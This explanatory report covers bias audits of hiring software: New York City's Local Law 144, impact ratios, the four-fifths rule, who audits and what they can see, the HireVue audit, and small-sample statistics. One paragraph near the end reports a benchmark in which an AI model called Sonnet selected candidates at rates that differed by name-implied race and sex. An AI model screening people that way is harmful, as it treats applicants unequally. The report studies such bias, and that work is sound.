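# Independent bias audits of systems that infer skills and make decisions about people

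## What an independent bias audit examines

In an independent bias audit, someone who did not build or sell an automated decision system and does not use it examines whether it treats groups of people differently. An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people. Employers, lenders and public agencies use such software to sort applicants. Much of it relies on skill inference, which means estimating a person's abilities or traits from indirect evidence such as a résumé, a game or a voice recording. Most of the public evidence about independent bias audits comes from hiring, because New York City requires employers to publish the results.

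### From evidence to decision

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a data analyst. She uploads a résumé, plays a short online game that measures her reaction times and appetite for risk, and answers a few questions aloud to her laptop camera. Software transcribes the recording, extracts features from all this material and passes them to a model. The model estimates that she has strong numerical reasoning and middling communication skills. A formula combines the estimates into a score of 0.57. The employer has set the cut-off at 0.60, so the system recommends against an interview, and a recruiter with several hundred applications to review accepts the recommendation.

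Her case is invented, but the kind of system involved is ordinary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), a paper on what auditors need to see, describes a similar pipeline in which software sorts an application into a job category, runs the algorithm for that category, produces a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold.

Differences between groups can arise at any stage of this process, starting with the evidence. If the transcription software makes more mistakes with one accent than with another, the model receives less accurate transcripts for applicants with that accent, however well they answered. A gap in a résumé may be due to childcare and unrelated to skill.

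Inferring skills adds risks that come from the training examples and from what the developer trains the model to predict. Cen and Alur note that over- or under-representation of a population in the training examples can lead to bias. A model trained to predict managers' old performance ratings will learn the managers' preferences along with any information the ratings contain about skill.

The audit then examines the cut-off score, which often isn't a neutral choice. The same set of scores can produce a small gap between men and women at a low cut-off and a large gap at a high one.

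A recruiter makes the final decision, and may follow the software's recommendation for most applicants but overrule it for a few, who may not be a random selection. In *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the bias audits that employers and vendors published in New York, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out that hiring usually involves several connected tools as well as people, and that some job seekers bypass the software through informal channels. An audit of one tool therefore covers only part of what happens to an applicant, and how much it covers depends on the stage at which the auditor counts outcomes. An auditor who counts the software's recommendations leaves out the recruiter's choices, while one who counts interview invitations mixes those choices with the software's. New York's rules permit either, and Cen and Alur list this among the things the city left unspecified.

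### Who does the examining

The word "audit" is used for several quite different activities. Cen and Alur sort them by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. An internal auditor comes from inside the organisation, an external auditor is an outsider it hires, and a third-party auditor is an outsider it does not hire, such as a journalist, a non-profit or a regulator.

A vendor testing its own product has the training data and the code, and can repair faults before anyone buys the product, so internal testing is probably where most faults are cheapest to fix. But the vendor also has a product to sell, and outsiders must rely on its account of what it tested and what it left out.

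The independent bias audits in New York are external in Cen and Alur's sense. The auditor must have no role in the tool and no stake in the companies behind it, but a client still commissions the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guidance, confirms that a vendor may commission an independent audit of its own product and coordinate the data collection. This leaves room for what Gerchick and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, call "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model version that gives the most flattering figures, much as a researcher might rerun an analysis until a result looks significant.

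Researchers and journalists sometimes study a system without the company's cooperation, or even its knowledge. One method is the "sock puppet" audit, in which the auditor writes a program that impersonates users of an online platform and records the responses. Outside studies brought possible discrimination in criminal justice algorithms and facial recognition to public attention. Their advantage is that the company doesn't choose the question or edit the findings, but outsiders normally cannot see the applicants' records or the decisions that followed.

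Regulators also inspect companies from outside, but they have legal powers. In the European Union, data protection authorities have broad authority to test whether companies comply with privacy law, though they must handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Such regulators can demand records that a journalist could not get, and their inspections can lead to penalties.

The auditor's access matters as much as the auditor's independence. Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its learned parameters, and the finished model. Any of the first three can reveal an obvious flaw, but the same data or design can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor can see how the system behaves only by testing the finished model. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least "black-box"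 access, the ability to choose inputs and observe the outputs. They compare this to crash-testing a car without taking the engine apart.

An auditor can complete the calculations that New York City requires without submitting any test résumés. The calculations normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, so a table of applicants, their groups and their outcomes is enough. An auditor cannot tell from that table whether two equally capable applicants from different groups would have received the same score.

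### Selection rate, impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The arithmetic at the centre of these audits is short. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances:

- men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- women: 40 / 100 = 0.40

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one:

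- men: 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00
- women: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

(For a tool that gives scores, New York replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.)

US agencies have long applied the four-fifths rule to such ratios. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so it is not flagged. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78 and would have been flagged.

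Changing the cut-off can change the ratio just as easily. Suppose the employer raises it, and 20 of the men and 12 of the women now pass. The women's ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.60, although nobody's score has changed. An auditor also can't tell the cause from the ratio alone, because poor transcription, skewed training data and a badly placed cut-off could all produce 0.60.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law, has described the four-fifths rule as "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note. The legal test under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is different. A hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effects alone, a theory called disparate impact. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the person suing must first show that a particular selection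 procedure causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. So an employer with a ratio of 0.70 may have a good defence if the tool measures something the job requires, and a ratio of 0.85 does not by itself rule out liability.

The rule's official standing is now also in doubt. It comes from the EEOC's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of Title VII, including these guidelines, are unconstitutional. According to the department's summary, an employer should only have to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, and the person suing should have to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

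The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face liability for disparate impact, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, with final action tentatively scheduled for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Even if that happens, the disparate-impact test will remain in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it.

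New York City's audits do not depend on the guidelines to calculate impact ratios, because the city wrote the formula into its own rules. Their choice of groups to compare is more vulnerable to federal changes, because the city took its sex and race categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC each year. On 8 December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may eventually have to write out the list of categories itself.

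### What New York City requires

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The city's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, describes it in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) as the first law of its kind in the nation. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", hiring and promotion software that the law defines fairly narrowly. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year.

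The auditor must calculate impact ratios for men and women, for each racial or ethnic category, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women or Asian men. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, an explanation of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The summary must also give the date the employer began using the tool.

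The combinations can bring out differences that the broader categories hide. The city's rules include a worked example, with invented figures, for a tool that screens résumés. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
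| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selects men and women at almost the same rate, and the lowest impact ratio by race is 0.84. When sex and race are combined, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. That ratio is based on 17 people, and it would have been about 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. Impact ratios are least reliable for the smallest groups, and the rules let the auditor omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of applicants, as Native American women do here. The summary must then explain the omission and still report the group's number of applicants and selection rate.

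Local Law 144 sets no passing score. In another of the city's invented examples, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, both far below four-fifths. The city uses these figures to show how to do the calculation and attaches no consequence to them. An employer with the same results could publish them, keep using the tool and comply fully with the law.

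Companies have to prove that an audit took place and that they published its summary. According to the department's guidance, the law does not require any specific action based on the results, though employers must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination. The department acts on missing audits and notices, and it refers applicants who complain of discrimination by the tool itself to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Press coverage in the summer of 2023 often gave a different impression, and Gerchick and colleagues quote news reports that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

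## Setting the scope and choosing the auditor

Deciding what an audit will examine and who will carry it out comes before calculating any impact ratio, and these choices limit what a favourable result can mean. A much-disputed early example is the audit of HireVue, which sells video interviews and game-based tests to employers. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, which did the work in April and May 2020. HireVue published the report in January 2021, about two and a half years before New York began enforcing its audit law.

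### The tool, the decision and the applicants

ORCAA examined one use of one product, a set of ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers, including students recruited on campus (*Description of Algorithmic Audit*, 2020). Software used candidates' recorded answers and game results to score them on eight competencies, such as adaptability and cognitive ability. The employer then ranked the candidates, interviewed the highest-ranked in person, rejected the lowest-ranked and passed the rest to a human reviewer.

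HireVue also sold custom assessments, built to predict an outcome the employer chose, such as sales or performance reviews. ORCAA left these out of its audit. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a Brookings Institution policy paper, criticises the audit for missing the types of model most likely to produce biased results.

The auditor also has to decide which version of a product to examine. Some of HireVue's older models used candidates' facial movements. HireVue had stopped building such features into new models and was removing them from existing ones as each came up for its annual review. Meanwhile, customers could be using both kinds, and a good audit result for one would be little evidence about the other.

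The scope also includes which decision to audit. New York's law covers screening at any point in hiring or promotion, but only for people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that an employer needs no audit for software that scans a résumé bank, contacts potential candidates or invites people to apply. If that software never contacts older women, they won't appear in any selection rate. The law also leaves out tools that assign work or discipline employees. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the New York system works in practice, reports that one local coalition opposed the law for that reason.

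Some people drop out of the figures even after they apply. HireVue found suggestive evidence that candidates from some groups were more likely than others to abandon an assessment after starting it, and it had no data on people who gave up before starting. Software also set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to analyse, and the proportion differed between ethnic groups. A major cause was very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. ORCAA gives no figures for how those candidates then scored, so it is unclear whether the change helped them. An auditor who had looked only at the algorithm's scores would have missed the gap in how often videos were set aside.

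A New York audit may combine records from different employers and types of job. The employer may also limit the data to one region or period, but the audit should then include the reason.

### Groups the required audit leaves out

New York requires impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Groves and colleagues point out that the required audit omits disability, age and religion, all of which employment discrimination law protects. A game that measures reaction times might give low scores to applicants over 55 and to people with a hand tremor. The published ratios could all still be close to 1.00 if those applicants were spread fairly evenly across the sex and race categories.

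Age would be fairly easy to add. HireVue was already testing its models for differences by age in 2020, along with gender, race and ethnicity. Disability is harder, because employers often don't ask about it during an application and an auditor can't easily infer it. It also covers so many conditions that a single selection rate for all disabled applicants could hide a serious barrier for a few of them.

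ORCAA used interviews to examine disability. Its interviewees included an organisation representing neuro-atypical candidates, which had earlier checked HireVue's interview questions for words those candidates might misunderstand. The audit also recorded a concern that people with speech disorders might find video recording disconcerting. Interviews like these can identify a barrier that affects too few people to show up in a ratio comparing groups.

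New York City deals with disability mainly through the notice applicants receive. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation or an alternative selection process, if other laws make one available. The city's own rules do not require the employer to offer an alternative process.

In January 2023 HireVue began a set of audits under the city's proposed rules, examining its competency-based and game-based algorithms across several job levels and uses. They covered much more of what the company sold than ORCAA's earlier work had, but they tested only for bias by race, gender and the combination of the two.

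### Which tools New York's law covers

Employers in New York have to make another scoping decision before any of these, which is whether the law applies to their tool at all. The law covers software whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations. The employer must do one of the following:

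- rely on the tool's output alone, with no other factors considered;
- use the output as one of several criteria and give it more weight than any other; or
- use the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The applicant for the data analyst's job scored 0.57, below the cut-off of 0.60. The law covers the tool if the employer automatically rejects everyone below the cut-off, but not if a recruiter gives 30% of the weight to the score, 35% to education and 35% to experience. Equal weights would also put the tool outside the law, because the score has to count for more than any other criterion. Yet if most applicants have similar degrees and experience, interviews will still depend largely on the score.

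Few recruiters write down percentages like these. Groves and colleagues observe that how far a tool "assists" a decision depends on the people and the organisation using it, so two employers could buy the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit. Each employer decides for itself, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision. A company that publishes no audit may therefore be breaking the law, or it may have decided that its tool is exempt.

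The rule has two less obvious limits. It covers a tool only if a computer chooses at least some of the inputs and their relative importance, so a scoring formula whose weights a manager sets by hand is outside the law, even if the manager chose them to discriminate. It also excludes software that only transcribes or translates. A speech-to-text program that makes more mistakes with some accents needs no audit of its own, even though its mistakes may lower the scores that a second, audited tool produces.

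The reasons the definition became so narrow are partly disputed. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 and analysed the 46 public comments submitted in the final round of rule-making. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters asked the city to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues conclude that this lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

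The study also describes the "substantially assist" language as a last-minute addition, but the phrase is already in the law that the council passed in 2021. The restrictive reading of it came later. Ray and Paretti (2022), in *New York City Proposes Rules on Automated Employment Decision Tools*, reported that the city's first draft rule, in September 2022, already defined and limited the phrase. The city changed the definition of a covered tool again that December "to ensure greater focus", in its own words, but its final revision widened part of the definition by expanding what counts as machine learning or artificial intelligence.

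The claim about lobbying is plausible, but it rests on the interviewees' accounts and on the fact that industry got what it asked for. The researchers also weren't neutral observers, since they disclose that some of them were among the civil society commenters.

### Who counts as independent, and who pays

The final rule disqualifies anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Auditors don't need a licence or an exam, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

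The rule leaves much about auditors' independence open. Many of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed already had a relationship with the companies they audited. Some sold other services alongside the audit, such as legal advice, training or help with managing data. Two interviewees contrasted this with financial auditing, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids auditors to sell certain other services to their audit clients. The researchers also heard of early audits that employers had carried out in-house, on the theory that a different department counted as independent. The rule's ban on auditors who work for the employer seems to exclude this.

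The interviewees disagreed about whether it is a problem for auditors to give advice. One said that working closely with clients on their data made for a better audit. Two others thought that auditors should give a verdict without guidance. They declined to call themselves auditors because they gave guidance themselves. They also said that broader consulting on responsible AI paid better than only helping companies with an audit. Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, an organisation that trains AI auditors, takes the stricter view. He said in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that reports like HireVue's were "a consulting gig", because there were no independent standards, no certified practitioners and no rule against feeding advice back to the company.

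Payment is a harder problem because the audited company usually pays the auditor. A company that dislikes one auditor's standards can look for a more lenient one. Financial regulators call this opinion shopping, and it may lose business for auditors with strict rules about independence. Brookings recommends that the company pay before it learns the results and that the auditor have no other financial relationship with it. In an audit of pymetrics, another vendor of hiring software, university researchers received their funding as a grant paid in advance. Paying in advance prevents the company from withholding the fee, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

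Another weakness of voluntary audits is that companies with something to hide can decline them. O'Neil told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that she most often lost work because lawyers feared learning of a problem the company couldn't fix, because the company would then lose "plausible deniability". Compulsory audits should remove that choice, but New York's definition leaves some of it to employers who can argue that their tools are exempt.

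### What the auditor gets to see

The auditor also needs access to the data. New York places the legal duty on employers, but the vendor often holds the records and controls the model. The city chose employers largely because many vendors are outside its jurisdiction. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance, and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said that confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access.

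Auditors also had trouble getting data from clients. One said some clients were "frugal" with data until the first results showed a problem. Another described clients who had never recorded ethnicity or gender and thought this meant their tools couldn't be biased. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Some auditors guessed missing demographic information from applicants' names, which the city forbids, at least for historical data.

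Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing which records to use. One told the researchers that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, but a reader of the published ratios couldn't tell whether an auditor had.

An auditor who can submit inputs and see the outputs can test cases that aren't in existing records. For example, the auditor might submit two résumés that are identical except for a gap in employment and compare the scores. This kind of test doesn't explain why the scores differ, and the auditor may not think to test some important cases.

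Access to the model's workings helps with both problems. HireVue told ORCAA that it tested every variable in its models for correlation with race, gender and age, and dropped those that were highly correlated but contributed little to the prediction. An auditor with the code and training data could repeat that test, see which variables HireVue had kept and design test cases around them. Brookings argues that auditors need unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models, and that they shouldn't assume the company is acting in good faith. The company can still keep this material from the public, so trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold it from the auditor.

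An auditor also can't learn from code how an employer sets the cut-off or how often a recruiter ignores the score. Some of ORCAA's most useful findings, such as the unequal rates at which software set videos aside, came from an audit based on documents and interviews. The Markup reported that ORCAA did not examine HireVue's code or training data. HireVue said it had not restricted access and had supplied every analysis ORCAA requested. Both accounts can be true, because ORCAA could ask for any figures it wanted but HireVue's staff produced them.

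### An audit that goes beyond ratios

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe a fuller method that they call the criterion audit and have used for New York's law. It borrows from financial auditing. The auditor starts with a public list of requirements and decides, on the evidence, whether the company has met each one. For New York there are 14 requirements in three parts:

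| Part | What the company must show | One of the detailed requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | How it defined the tool, the data, the groups and a favourable outcome, and what the ratios were | An explanation for any ratio below 0.8 |
| Governance | That a named person or committee is responsible for the risk of bias and has done the job | Evidence that this party can influence changes to the product |
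| Risk assessment | That it has identified and evaluated the ways the tool could be biased | Evidence that it considered the views of several affected groups |

The law requires only the ratios. Lam and colleagues added the other two parts because they think an auditor can't judge whether the ratios are sound without knowing how the company decided what to measure. Suppose a tool shows recruiters candidates in pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. A risk assessment should reveal this. The auditor checking the ratios can then ask whether the company counted a place on the first page as the favourable outcome, or something less important.

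The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to establish what the tool does and how the company uses it. The company then submits documents for each requirement. The auditor forms a first opinion and asks for more documents where the evidence is weak. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report showing which requirements the company met and certifies whether the system passed or failed.

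Under this method, the company usually does its own bias testing and the auditor checks the work. In *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System*, BABL AI, the firm where Lam and colleagues all work, describes its role as giving an opinion on the company's assertions about its testing. Lam and colleagues argue that this makes the auditor more independent, because auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The risk of rubber-stamping is serious, because a company that tests its own product chooses the data and the outcome, and the auditor sees those choices only through the company's documents.

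A pass also means less than it may appear to, because a ratio below 0.8 calls for an explanation and the method sets no figure at which the tool must fail. The authors acknowledge that their firm has a commercial interest in audits becoming widespread, and that their method can achieve less because New York doesn't require any action on bias. Still, unlike a table of ratios, the governance requirements establish who inside the company would have to act on a bad result.

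### A narrow audit and a broad claim

ORCAA wrote in its report that its work was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that the case it studied was not necessarily common or representative of the company's business. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case because more can be learned from difficult cases. ORCAA also disclosed that it relied on HireVue's account of which repairs the company had made. Work on how accents affected the scores was still in progress.

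HireVue's press release and a blog post by its chief data scientist could both easily lead a reader to think that ORCAA had approved the company's assessments in general. ORCAA's main finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", which in context meant the ready-made assessments it had examined. The press release (HireVue, 2021), which described the assessment as "a representative use case", changed the wording of the finding to "[HireVue] assessments". The blog post, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), also inserted the company's name, but without the brackets.

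When several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit, the company told The Markup that its press release had specified the scenario and that anyone could read the report. It also said that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one case, and that this case overlapped substantially with the assessments most HireVue candidates take. These are fair points about the choice of case, but they don't explain why the company used the word "representative" when the auditor had expressly declined to. Brookings adds that HireVue had put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement, which would have made it harder for critics to quote the auditor's caveats.

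There are still good reasons to keep an audit narrow. Calculating impact ratios takes little more than a table of applicants and outcomes, so small companies can afford it, and readers can compare the results if auditors define the outcomes in the same way. One expert told HR Brew that a good audit standard might take "a decade or two" to develop, and that it would be a mistake to wait when the four-fifths rule was good enough to start with. Auditors also have limited expertise. HireVue hired a separate specialist to examine whether its assessments were scientifically sound, and says he reviewed nearly 1,000 pages of documents. Dividing the questions this way is sensible as long as nobody presents the answer to one as the answer to all.

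People who rely on an audit may not know how little it covers. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, warns that a poorly designed audit can legitimise a discriminatory system. An employer choosing software may see only the word "audited", and a rejected applicant is even less likely to look up the auditor's caveats. Lam and colleagues suggest that audit reports should state what was in and out of scope. ORCAA's report did so on its first two pages, but HireVue's press release left out the warning that the audit was not comprehensive.

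## Measuring differences between groups

Once the auditor has the records, the calculation New York requires is mostly counting and division. The hard parts are deciding what to count and judging how much of the result could be due to chance or to missing data on applicants' race or sex.

### From applicant records to impact ratios

Suppose 430 people apply for a job and a tool recommends some of them for interviews. The auditor starts with a table that has one row per applicant, showing the person's sex, race or ethnicity, and whether the tool recommended an interview. Thirty applicants didn't give their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there are. The auditor then calculates selection rates and impact ratios for the other 400 by sex, by race and by the two combined:

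| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.91 |
| White | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.91 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.83 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |

Women have a ratio of 0.91, and so do Black applicants. An auditor who calculated only these ratios would miss the 0.67 ratio for Black women, because the high rates for white women and Black men pull up both averages. Each set of groups also has its own comparison rate. The auditor divides the rate for all women by the men's rate of 55%, but divides the rate for Black women by 60%.

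The three sets describe the same people, so their totals should agree, but they don't in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's worked example for a résumé-screening tool. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, and a ratio of 0.97. The combined table lists 395 Hispanic men and women, 172 of them selected, which would make the ratio 0.84. Thirteen extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections. The figures are invented, but Gerchick and colleagues found similar mistakes in real audits, including selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table.

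The auditor also has to decide which outcome counts as "selected". It is usually the one the applicant wants, but some tools, such as HackerRank's plagiarism detector, pick people out for suspicion. Suppose such a tool flags 2% of men and 4% of women. If the auditor counts flags as selections, the ratio is 1.00 for women and 0.50 for men, so men seem worse off. If the auditor counts the people who are not flagged, the ratio for women is 0.98 and there seems to be no problem, although women are twice as likely to be flagged. Gerchick and colleagues left HackerRank's tools out of their analysis of ratios because selection was not the preferred outcome.

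### Sample size and chance

An impact ratio doesn't reflect how many people it is based on. In the earlier example, the women's ratio was 0.80, based on 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The ratio would be the same with 400 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, but with the smaller groups the gap could easily be due to chance.

One common check is the two-sample z-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of applications screened by the vendor pymetrics, use this version:

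z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example p is 0.45, because the tool advances 90 of 200 people, or 900 of 2,000. The results are:

- with 100 people in each group: 0.10 / √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.02) ≈ 1.42
- with 1,000 people in each group: 0.10 / √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.002) ≈ 4.49

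The usual threshold for the z-score is 1.96. If a tool treated two groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 20. It would produce a gap as large as the one in the smaller sample about one time in six, so 100 people per group are too few to tell whether that gap is due to chance. At these selection rates, the z-score reaches 1.96 at about 190 people per group.

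With very large samples, the test has the opposite weakness, because even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a tool selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, z is about 4.5, although the impact ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious. Bommasani and colleagues therefore find adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

The two tests can easily disagree. In the city's résumé-screening example, the 17 Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, below the 0.8 threshold, but a z of only 0.89 when compared with white men, the group with the highest rate. The 226 Black men have a ratio of 0.806, just above the threshold, but a z of 2.45. The four-fifths rule therefore flags the gap that is more likely to be due to chance and misses the other.

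Even the 2.45 should be read with some caution, because the combined table has 14 groups and so 13 comparisons with the leading one. If the tool treated all groups equally and the comparisons were independent, there would still be nearly an even chance that at least one of them would exceed 1.96. The leading group may also lead partly by chance, which makes every other group look worse. Bommasani and colleagues, who test hundreds of jobs, also report results with a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. An auditor with data from one small employer rarely has enough applicants for many differences to remain significant after such a correction.

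*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions, using 24 invented profiles with names that suggest different races and sexes. In one hiring test, a model called Sonnet selected 50.0% of the profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. That was the only one of 34 ratios below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The difference was also statistically significant in a separate test, but *AgentFairBench* treats it as a screening result and warns that the four-fifths rule, which makes no allowance for sampling error, is easily triggered with a sample this small.

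*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the number of people needed to establish that a system performs differently for two groups. The more people needed, the less biased the system is. By the simple calculation above, it takes about 190 people per group to distinguish selection rates of 50% and 40%, and about 770 to distinguish rates of 50% and 45%. This measure doesn't depend on how many applicants an employer happened to have, but it would probably mean less to a job seeker than a ratio does.

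### Groups too small to measure

Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors frequently used New York's option to omit ratios for groups that made up less than 2% of the data. The omitted groups were often Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and American Indian or Alaska Native applicants.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino argue that New York City should stop letting auditors leave groups that make up less than 2% of applicants out of the combined ratios. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits. They cite census figures showing that several groups fall below 2% of the city's population. American Indian and Alaska Native women make up about 0.1%, and women of two or more races (about 129,000 people) make up 1.8%. If applicants resembled the city's population, an auditor could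 leave out all of these groups, however many people applied.

Their objection is strongest for large audits. In a data set of a million applicants, 2% is 20,000 people, more than enough for a reliable ratio. In a data set of 200, 2% is four people, so the auditor must calculate a ratio even for a group of five. A minimum number of people would address the statistical problem more directly than a minimum share. Bommasani and colleagues, for instance, included a job in their analysis only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Abolishing the 2% option without replacing it would add many ratios that mean very little.

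A small group with the highest rate can also distort every other group's results. In the city's invented "culture fit" example, Hispanic men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest scoring rate in the combined table, 75%. The second group has only four members, and three of them scored above the median. If the fourth had too, that group's rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 with no change in their own scores.

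Some auditors avoid this by choosing a larger group for the comparison. One of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined apparently used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data, which left a smaller group with a ratio above 1. An auditor who follows the city's formula exactly can't get a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes led it to use a comparison group that didn't have the highest rate.

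The z-test relies on an approximation that gets worse as groups shrink, so other methods are better for small numbers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the counts of people selected and rejected. It also estimates a range for each impact ratio by repeatedly resampling the jobs in the data and recalculating the ratio. Reporting a ratio as "0.79, plausibly between 0.4 and 1.2" instead of 0.789 would make it much harder to misread.

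### Scores and the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose a cut-off. For these tools, New York uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An auditor can calculate it without knowing any employer's cut-off, which helps when a vendor has dozens of customers. But the rate reflects a cut-off that advances half the applicants, and many employers advance far fewer.

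Suppose two groups are the same size, and 52% of one and 48% of the other score above the median. An audit that followed the city's formula would report an impact ratio of 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that includes 13% of the first group and 7% of the second, the ratio of their interview rates is 7/13, or 0.54.

The invented applicant for the data analyst job, who scored 0.57 against a cut-off of 0.60, could be part of the discrepancy. If the median score was 0.50, the audit would count her as a success even though the tool had recommended against interviewing her.

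The city's first draft used average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, a critique of the city's formulas, argue that neither version can reliably detect bias. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average and median score, 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 6 and 14, both formulas give a perfect ratio of 1.00. With a cut-off of 70, however, about 8% of the more varied group would pass and almost nobody in the other. With a cut-off of 40, the less varied group would do better, with 95% passing against about 76% of the more varied group.

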